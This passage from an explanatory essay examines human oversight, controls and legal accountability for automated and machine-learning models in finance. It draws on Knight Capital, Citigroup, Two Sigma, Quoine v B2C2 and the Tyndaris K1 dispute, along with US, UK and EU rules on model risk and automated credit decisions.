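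Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. Its New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled every order. Limits also need to be kept up to date. During the pandemic, Citigroup had raised the share price move that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed that change for two years.

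### What carries over to a learned model

Both cases are relevant to learned models because hard limits, alerts and shutdown procedures don't depend on how a system reaches its decisions. A $4 billion limit stops a $444 billion basket whether a typist, a hand-written program or a neural network created it. A learned model that places orders can also repeat a mistake as fast as Knight's program did, so its overseers would have the same trouble keeping up.

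The errors at Knight and Citigroup differed from many that a learned model makes, because anyone who looked at the right number could see that something was badly wrong. A credit model that rates 17% borrowers at 12% produces nothing so strange, and its loans all pass the size limits. The clearing bank's network, which flagged unusual trading by clients, would have been well suited to catching Knight's error but would probably not detect a model that had been slightly wrong since its first day.

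Limits on each account can also miss what a group of models does together. When the cryptocurrency accounts that shared a Qwen model rushed into the same token, each order could have been within its account's limit. A firm that runs many agents needs a limit on their combined position. In 2012, Knight had no automatic limit on the whole firm's position.

A neural network is also harder to repair than conventional trading software. Knight could trace its loss to an old function on its servers and delete that function. An investigator may not find an equivalent line in a neural network, so the firm may have to retrain the model without knowing whether the fault will return. Going back to an earlier version can also make matters worse, as it did at Knight, so staff should stop the system before they try to repair it.

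Stopping a system doesn't undo its trades. Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars of shares, and any quantitative fund that closed its positions during the losses of August 2007 missed the rebound. A firm that plans to switch off a trading model needs to decide beforehand who will manage the model's open positions.

### What American and British rules require

Trading rules mostly require automatic controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that connect directly to exchanges to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them.

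In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority requires firms that trade by algorithm to have suitable limits, prevent erroneous orders, and fully test and monitor their systems. The Financial Conduct Authority uses the definition of algorithmic trading in MiFID II, the European Union's main directive on financial markets. This definition covers trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention, whether it uses a learned model or rules that a person wrote.

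From 2011, the main reference for American banks' models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators recommend that a bank validate a model before using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it as conditions change. A bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. The same principles apply to a model from an outside supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

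SR 26-2 is guidance, so supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI (which includes language models) and AI agents because they are changing quickly. It therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language-model agent that reads the same application.

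An opinion piece in American Banker on the new guidance argued that regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit language models but wrong to leave nothing in its place. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the three regulators that issued the guidance. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) stated that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents.

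The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its own examiners. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The OCC suggests that banks apply stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

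The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework's two kinds of human control. Besides the familiar human in the loop, the framework describes a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. By that standard, Knight's staff were not on the loop for most of the 45 minutes, because they could see the positions but didn't know how to stop them. The framework indicates what examiners may ask about but doesn't impose requirements on banks.

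### What supervisors and firms say about agents

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a failure. The article relies on unnamed sources, but the questions it describes fit what the OCC published three weeks later.

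State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have also prepared for such examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk levels that examiners may use.

At discussions that the Bank of England (2026) summarized in February, several participants said that their usual approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. It relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they considered unrealistic for the most complex models. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a related concern among members that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents. These views come from people whose firms would bear the cost of stricter checks, but the alert example shows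 that the problem is real.

### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of human oversight argue that a firm can meet a human-in-the-loop requirement with someone who approves everything and understands little of it. The consultancy Deloitte warns that oversight may become "ceremonial" as people question and override a system less often. Firms also have a financial reason to let this happen. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, an interviewee, Hall, points out that running both AI agents and people costs more than running agents alone. A bank that must keep a reviewer can still save money by giving that person more cases and less time for each.

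Knight's approvals had become a formality even at the top. Its chief executive had to certify in 2012 that the firm's controls complied with the market access rule, but the document he signed stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error, which he did not notice. The reviews behind those signatures had mostly listed Knight's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not cover what would happen if the order program failed, which was the risk that caused the loss.

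Human oversight can be more than a formality if a firm gives reviewers a task they can do. Hard limits help because reviewers no longer have to catch a $444 billion order quickly, and can spend their time on cases that need their knowledge, such as a borrower's unexplained lawsuit. But someone still has to set and revise the limits, which Citigroup neglected to do.

Staged release gives overseers time to learn how a model fails before much money depends on it. A fund might let a new model make 3,000 small trades before raising its limit. If none is faulty, the fund can be about 95% confident that fewer than one trade in 1,000 would be faulty under the same conditions. That estimate may not hold under different conditions. Knight installed its code in stages, but the programme the code was for did not start until August 1, so the earlier stages could not test how the servers would handle the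 programme's orders. Similarly, a trial in a calm market does not test how a model trades in a volatile one.

Firms can also test the overseers. Coney, whom American Banker also interviewed, suggests occasionally putting errors into an AI system's output and recording whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer finds 20 of 40 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between about 35% and 65%. The bank can use that rate in the earlier calculation of what a check is worth.

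The planted errors have to resemble the ones the firm is worried about. A reviewer who spots a loan with an extra zero may still approve one based on a false explanation of falling sales. The firm must also keep the planted errors out of live trading, as Knight learned when it traded on test data. The PRA criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them. Sending a fake oversized basket through the whole chain could have shown that Citigroup's hard blocks would let much of it through and that its monitoring software would filter out most of the alerts.

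Such tests also help a firm interpret a falling override rate, which Deloitte treats as a warning sign. A reviewer may override a model less often because the model has improved or because the reviewer has stopped checking its output. The tests help distinguish the two, because only a reviewer who is still checking will keep finding the planted errors.

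## Who answers for the decision?

The firm that makes a loan or a trade usually answers for it to customers and regulators, even if nobody there can explain what its model did. Deciding who should answer for it inside the firm is harder, because the people who build, test, approve and supervise a model each control only part of the result. Courts and regulators have dealt with several such cases, though few involved a machine learning model.

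### One wrong record

Suppose a credit agency mistakenly adds a stranger's missed payments to the file of an applicant with the same name. A bank's model then gives her a default probability of 20% instead of 9%. The program refers the case to an underwriter, who refuses the loan because the bank's limit is 14.3%.

| Party | What it controls | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Credit agency | The payment record | Where the record came from |
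| Model builder | The inputs and the training | Why missed payments are an input |
| Validator | The tests before use | How often the model was wrong in those tests |
| Risk manager | The cut-off | Why the bank refuses above 14.3% |
| Underwriter | The referred case | What was on the screen |
| Bank | The whole arrangement | Whatever the others wrote down |

Several of these parties helped cause the refusal, since a correct record or a more curious underwriter could have prevented it. None of them can explain it fully. The underwriter can point to the score, and the builder can point to the missed payments, but only the agency can find out that those payments belong to someone else.

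The bank may be legally liable for a score even if it has never seen how the model produces it, and the model's builder may owe the applicant nothing even if they could explain the score in detail. Liability has to fall on a particular person or company, because an applicant can't sue the whole system of people and tools that Hutchins would say did the thinking.

### What a firm can't know about its model

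In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. ScienceNordic illustrates it with Nick Leeson, the trader who brought down Barings, a British bank more than 200 years old, in 1995. His early trades made a profit, but when later ones lost money, he tried to cover the losses with increasingly risky trades.

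Pay can cause or reduce this kind of problem. Suppose a trader receives 10% of any profit and pays nothing towards losses. On average, a bet with a 45% chance of gaining $1 million and a 55% chance of losing $1 million costs the firm $100,000 but earns the trader $45,000. If the firm also deducts 10% of losses from earlier bonuses, the trader loses $10,000 on average and has a reason to refuse the bet.

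A trading model has no bonus or career to lose. In *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (2022), Borch draws on 213 interviews to compare systems that follow human-written rules with systems that use machine learning. He finds that firms using some kinds of machine learning lack insight into how and why the system produces its trading rules, and that the resulting risks are greatest when markets change dramatically. He concludes that machine learning intensifies principal-agent problems and changes their form.

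A firm has to give a model more complete instructions than it gives an employee. An employee's contract can leave a lot unsaid because a sensible trader knows that the firm wants to survive a crisis. A model's builders have to put such aims into the data, the training objective or the limits on the model. If they reward profit over ten calm years and leave out how hard some assets are to sell in a panic, the model may build up large holdings of those assets. Cutting the builders' bonuses afterwards may improve the next model, but it won't change the one already trading.

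In some ways a model is easier to supervise than an employee. A firm can test a model on the same trading day a thousand times with different prices, which it can't do with a trader. A trader may also hide losses to keep a job, and a conventional forecasting model has no such motive. The main difficulty is that the firm can test only the conditions it thinks of. The people who build the model still have their own interests, and they can use the model to hide what they do.

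### Two Sigma's unlocked models

On January 16, 2025, the SEC (2025) announced settled charges against Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment firm in New York, for failing to address known weaknesses in its investment models. Staff had recognized the weaknesses by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. The SEC treated the delay as a breach of the firm's duty to its clients. It also charged Two Sigma with poor supervision and, separately, with breaking a rule that protects whistleblowers.

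Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and its two advisory companies each agreed to pay a $45 million penalty. They neither admitted nor denied the charges, according to InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*. The firm told InvestmentNews that it had reported the problem itself in 2023.

Eight months later the authorities charged a researcher. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The firm then traded in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

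A hidden copy of a model makes an average of forecasts less accurate because it counts the same forecast twice. Suppose a fund averages four forecasts whose errors are unrelated and equally large. If the fourth model instead copies the third without the fund's knowledge, the third forecast gets half the weight instead of a quarter. The error variance of the average then rises from 0.25 to 0.375 times that of a single forecast, an increase of 50%.

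*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes how Wu allegedly got past the firm's checks. Prosecutors say he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and changed their parameters after the firm had approved them. They say he received about $23 million in year-end pay as a result, and that when the firm found out about the changes, he made more to hide the earlier ones. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced these allegations.

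If the allegations are true, Wu's pay encouraged him to make his models look original, and the firm could not see that they weren't. Two Sigma's first problem was that it didn't know which version of its models was running, which has little to do with the opacity of neural networks. A firm can solve this problem by locking the approved version, keeping a copy and comparing the copy's forecasts with the live ones every day. The SEC held the firm to account for its weak controls before Wu, who is accused of exploiting them, had been tried, so Two Sigma may be both the victim of a fraud and at fault towards its clients.

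### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the judges could trace every step of what the programs had done and still disagreed about who should bear the loss. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making there, which means that it constantly offered to buy and sell. B2C2 was a trading firm that used the exchange. Things went wrong as follows:

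1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could no longer read prices on other exchanges.
2. The program stopped creating new orders, and the list of offers on the exchange grew thin.
3. B2C2's software needed a price to work from at all times. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it to fall back on 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, if there were too few offers to learn from. The market rate was about 0.04.
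4. On April 19, the exchange's software concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although filled orders were irreversible under its own terms. Quoine had also stated on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that it had not given users enough notice for this to become part of the contract.

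Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake. Under this doctrine, a court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it, or in some cases should have known it and behaved unconscionably. But no person on either side knew these trades were happening. Four of the five judges decided that a court should then look at what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept that price, and whether he set out to exploit it.

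The majority found that Boonen did not. He chose the price mainly to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought such a trade unlikely. The majority also held that the two customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, but the majority rejected a further claim for breach of trust.

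Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. Boonen had given his own answer at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to matter and took it as a sign that Boonen had not planned for such a failure. Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he saw no reason why people should have to accept an obvious error. He added that a mouse could have eaten through a cable and caused the same trades without anyone being at fault.

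Mance's test gives the fairer result here, because B2C2 gained about 3,080 bitcoin from a fault it recognized at once. The majority's test also protects a programmer who never thinks about who might accept an absurd price. But Mance's test would make trades less certain. It is easy to apply when a price is 250 times too high, but much harder when the price is 20% too high on a volatile day and the losing side would benefit from calling it a mistake.

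The majority limited their rule to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what someone programmed them to do. A trained neural network may meet the first condition, since its output for a given input can be fixed once training ends, but it doesn't meet the second in the ordinary sense, because nobody wrote its rules. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract. Mance's question would still have a useful answer for a learned model, but the majority's may not, because the builder might never have known that the model would offer that price.

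### The investor who wanted no people involved

A dispute in London came closer to the question of who pays when a machine learning model loses money. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), written by lawyers who had read the parties' court documents, sets out the facts. In 2017 Tyndaris, an investment manager in Monaco, agreed to manage an account for the company VWM, which wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. A supercomputer called K1 was to analyse news and social media, predict market sentiment, produce the trading signals and set the points at which to cut losses.

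Live trading began in December 2017 on an account whose notional size reached $2.5 billion. The account lost about $22 million, including $20 million on February 14, 2018, and VWM demanded that trading stop. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund* reported that the investor countersued for $23 million, claiming that Tyndaris had overpromised what its technology could do.

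The loss was less than 1% of the account's peak notional size, and a fund can lose that much in a day without anyone doing anything wrong. VWM therefore based its claim on what Tyndaris had said about K1. The parties disputed how K1 worked, how Tyndaris had tested it, whether the firm had the expertise to run it, and how much human intervention was appropriate. The last question was difficult for both sides because the investor had asked for no human intervention.

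Simmons & Simmons expected a trial in mid-2020 unless the parties settled. No judgment on the merits appears to have followed, so the case sets no precedent on who bears the losses of a fund run by AI. The firm's lawyers did not think a court would accept that the computer's independent decision had broken the link between the manager and the loss. They also warned that a manager who licenses a system from someone else could still be responsible to clients for its faults.

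### What a refused borrower can demand

An investor like VWM can negotiate a contract and hire lawyers, but someone who is refused a loan has to rely on the rights that the law gives everyone. Those rights differ between Europe and the United States.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give her own view and contest the result.

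The word "solely" might let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say the decision was the bank's, and the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked.

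In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data had been used and how, in terms she could understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to see them and weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

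For the applicant with the stranger's missed payments, such an explanation might be that without those payments the model would have put her at 9% and the bank would have lent to her. That would expose the error at once. This kind of explanation helps less when the data are correct because, like the explanation tools quants use, it doesn't show whether there is a good reason for the model's score.

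American law entitles rejected applicants to reasons but gives them no general right to have a person reconsider. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not say only that she failed to reach the required score. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the lender must also name the agency that supplied it, and she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders have no exemption for models too complex to explain. A regulator can withdraw guidance like this, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act.

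The reasons can be very short. Under the official commentary on the rules, "length of residence" is an acceptable reason, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees complained about this kind of answer. An American notice is therefore most useful when the lender has a fact wrong, since an applicant who reads "missed payments" and has never missed one knows what to dispute.

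### Managers, firms and suppliers

Making the firm liable is the simplest arrangement for customers, who don't have to find out which employee or program was at fault. It also gives the firm a reason to find that out itself. But shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and the people who made the decision may have left the firm by then.

British regulators try to deal with this by naming people in advance. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against the manager, but must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager responsible for a neural network therefore needs to have asked who tested it, what the tests covered and who can switch it off, but doesn't have to understand every weight in it.

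One penalty suggests how this could apply to models bought from suppliers. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier adequately. The case did not involve a machine learning model, but most firms in the Bank of England's latest survey relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about their AI, and a senior manager who relied only on such assurances could face the same criticism.

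The regime can also turn into paperwork, as the chief executive's certificate did at Knight.

Making the supplier liable has a clear advantage when only the supplier can see inside the model. Suppose a credit model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that would cost a bank $10 million. The supplier could halve that chance with $20,000 of extra testing, which would save an expected $50,000. The bank would have to spend $80,000 to achieve the same from outside, which is more than it would save. A supplier liable for the whole loss would do the testing. If its contract capped its liability at $500,000, the testing would save it only $2,500, so it would have no financial reason to do it.

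In finance, a supplier's responsibility depends largely on what the bank can negotiate. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability covers software, but mainly for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't help a fund that lost money or an applicant who was refused a loan. The SCHUFA ruling is an exception because it puts duties towards the applicant directly on the company that makes the score. A small bank that can't get a better contract could still ask for the supplier's test results, or buy a simpler model that its own staff can test more cheaply.

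### Does the person in the loop take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control, and so protects the technology the way a car's crumple zone protects passengers in a crash. A loan officer whom a bank employs to satisfy a rule such as the EU AI Act's oversight duty could easily end up in this position.

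Public cases in finance give this worry only limited support. After the Citigroup trader's mistake, regulators fined the firm and criticized its controls. The SEC brought its case over Knight's losses against the company, not the technician who missed a server. Wu does face charges, but for deliberate changes that he allegedly concealed, not for failing to notice an error.

These cases can't rule out the worry, though. Regulators publish fines, but firms seldom disclose whom they dismissed or whose bonus they cut, so the people most at risk may never appear in an official order.

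Defenders of human oversight are only partly right when they reply that the firm always remains answerable, so responsibility never disappears. Firms do largely answer for broken rules and broken promises, as Two Sigma's repayments and penalties suggest, but not for every loss. A fund manager normally owes clients reasonable care and honest marketing, but does not guarantee a profit. If VWM's manager had tested K1 properly and described it accurately, the investor would probably have had to bear the $22 million loss itself, even if nobody could explain the trades. A firm also can't compensate a good borrower it wrongly refused if neither ever finds out that the refusal was a mistake.

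The firm's liability also doesn't determine whom it blames internally, which can change the decisions that people make. Consider the earlier loan with a 20% chance of default, which was worth making only because the applicant's sister would guarantee part of the debt. Suppose the bank questions officers about a default only when they overrode the model. An officer who overrides the model and approves the loan has a 20% chance of being questioned. Refusing carries no such risk, because nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid. A cautious officer will therefore refuse the loan, and the bank won't benefit from the knowledge it employs the officer to provide.

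The bank could judge the officer on many overrides together. If 100 such loans each had a 20% chance of default, about 20 defaults would be normal and 35 would be a reason to question the officer's judgment. The bank could also compare missed errors with a normal rate. If tests with planted errors show that reviewers with two minutes per case catch one in 20, a reviewer who misses a real error has done no worse than most reviewers would, and the manager who set the time limit is more responsible for the miss.
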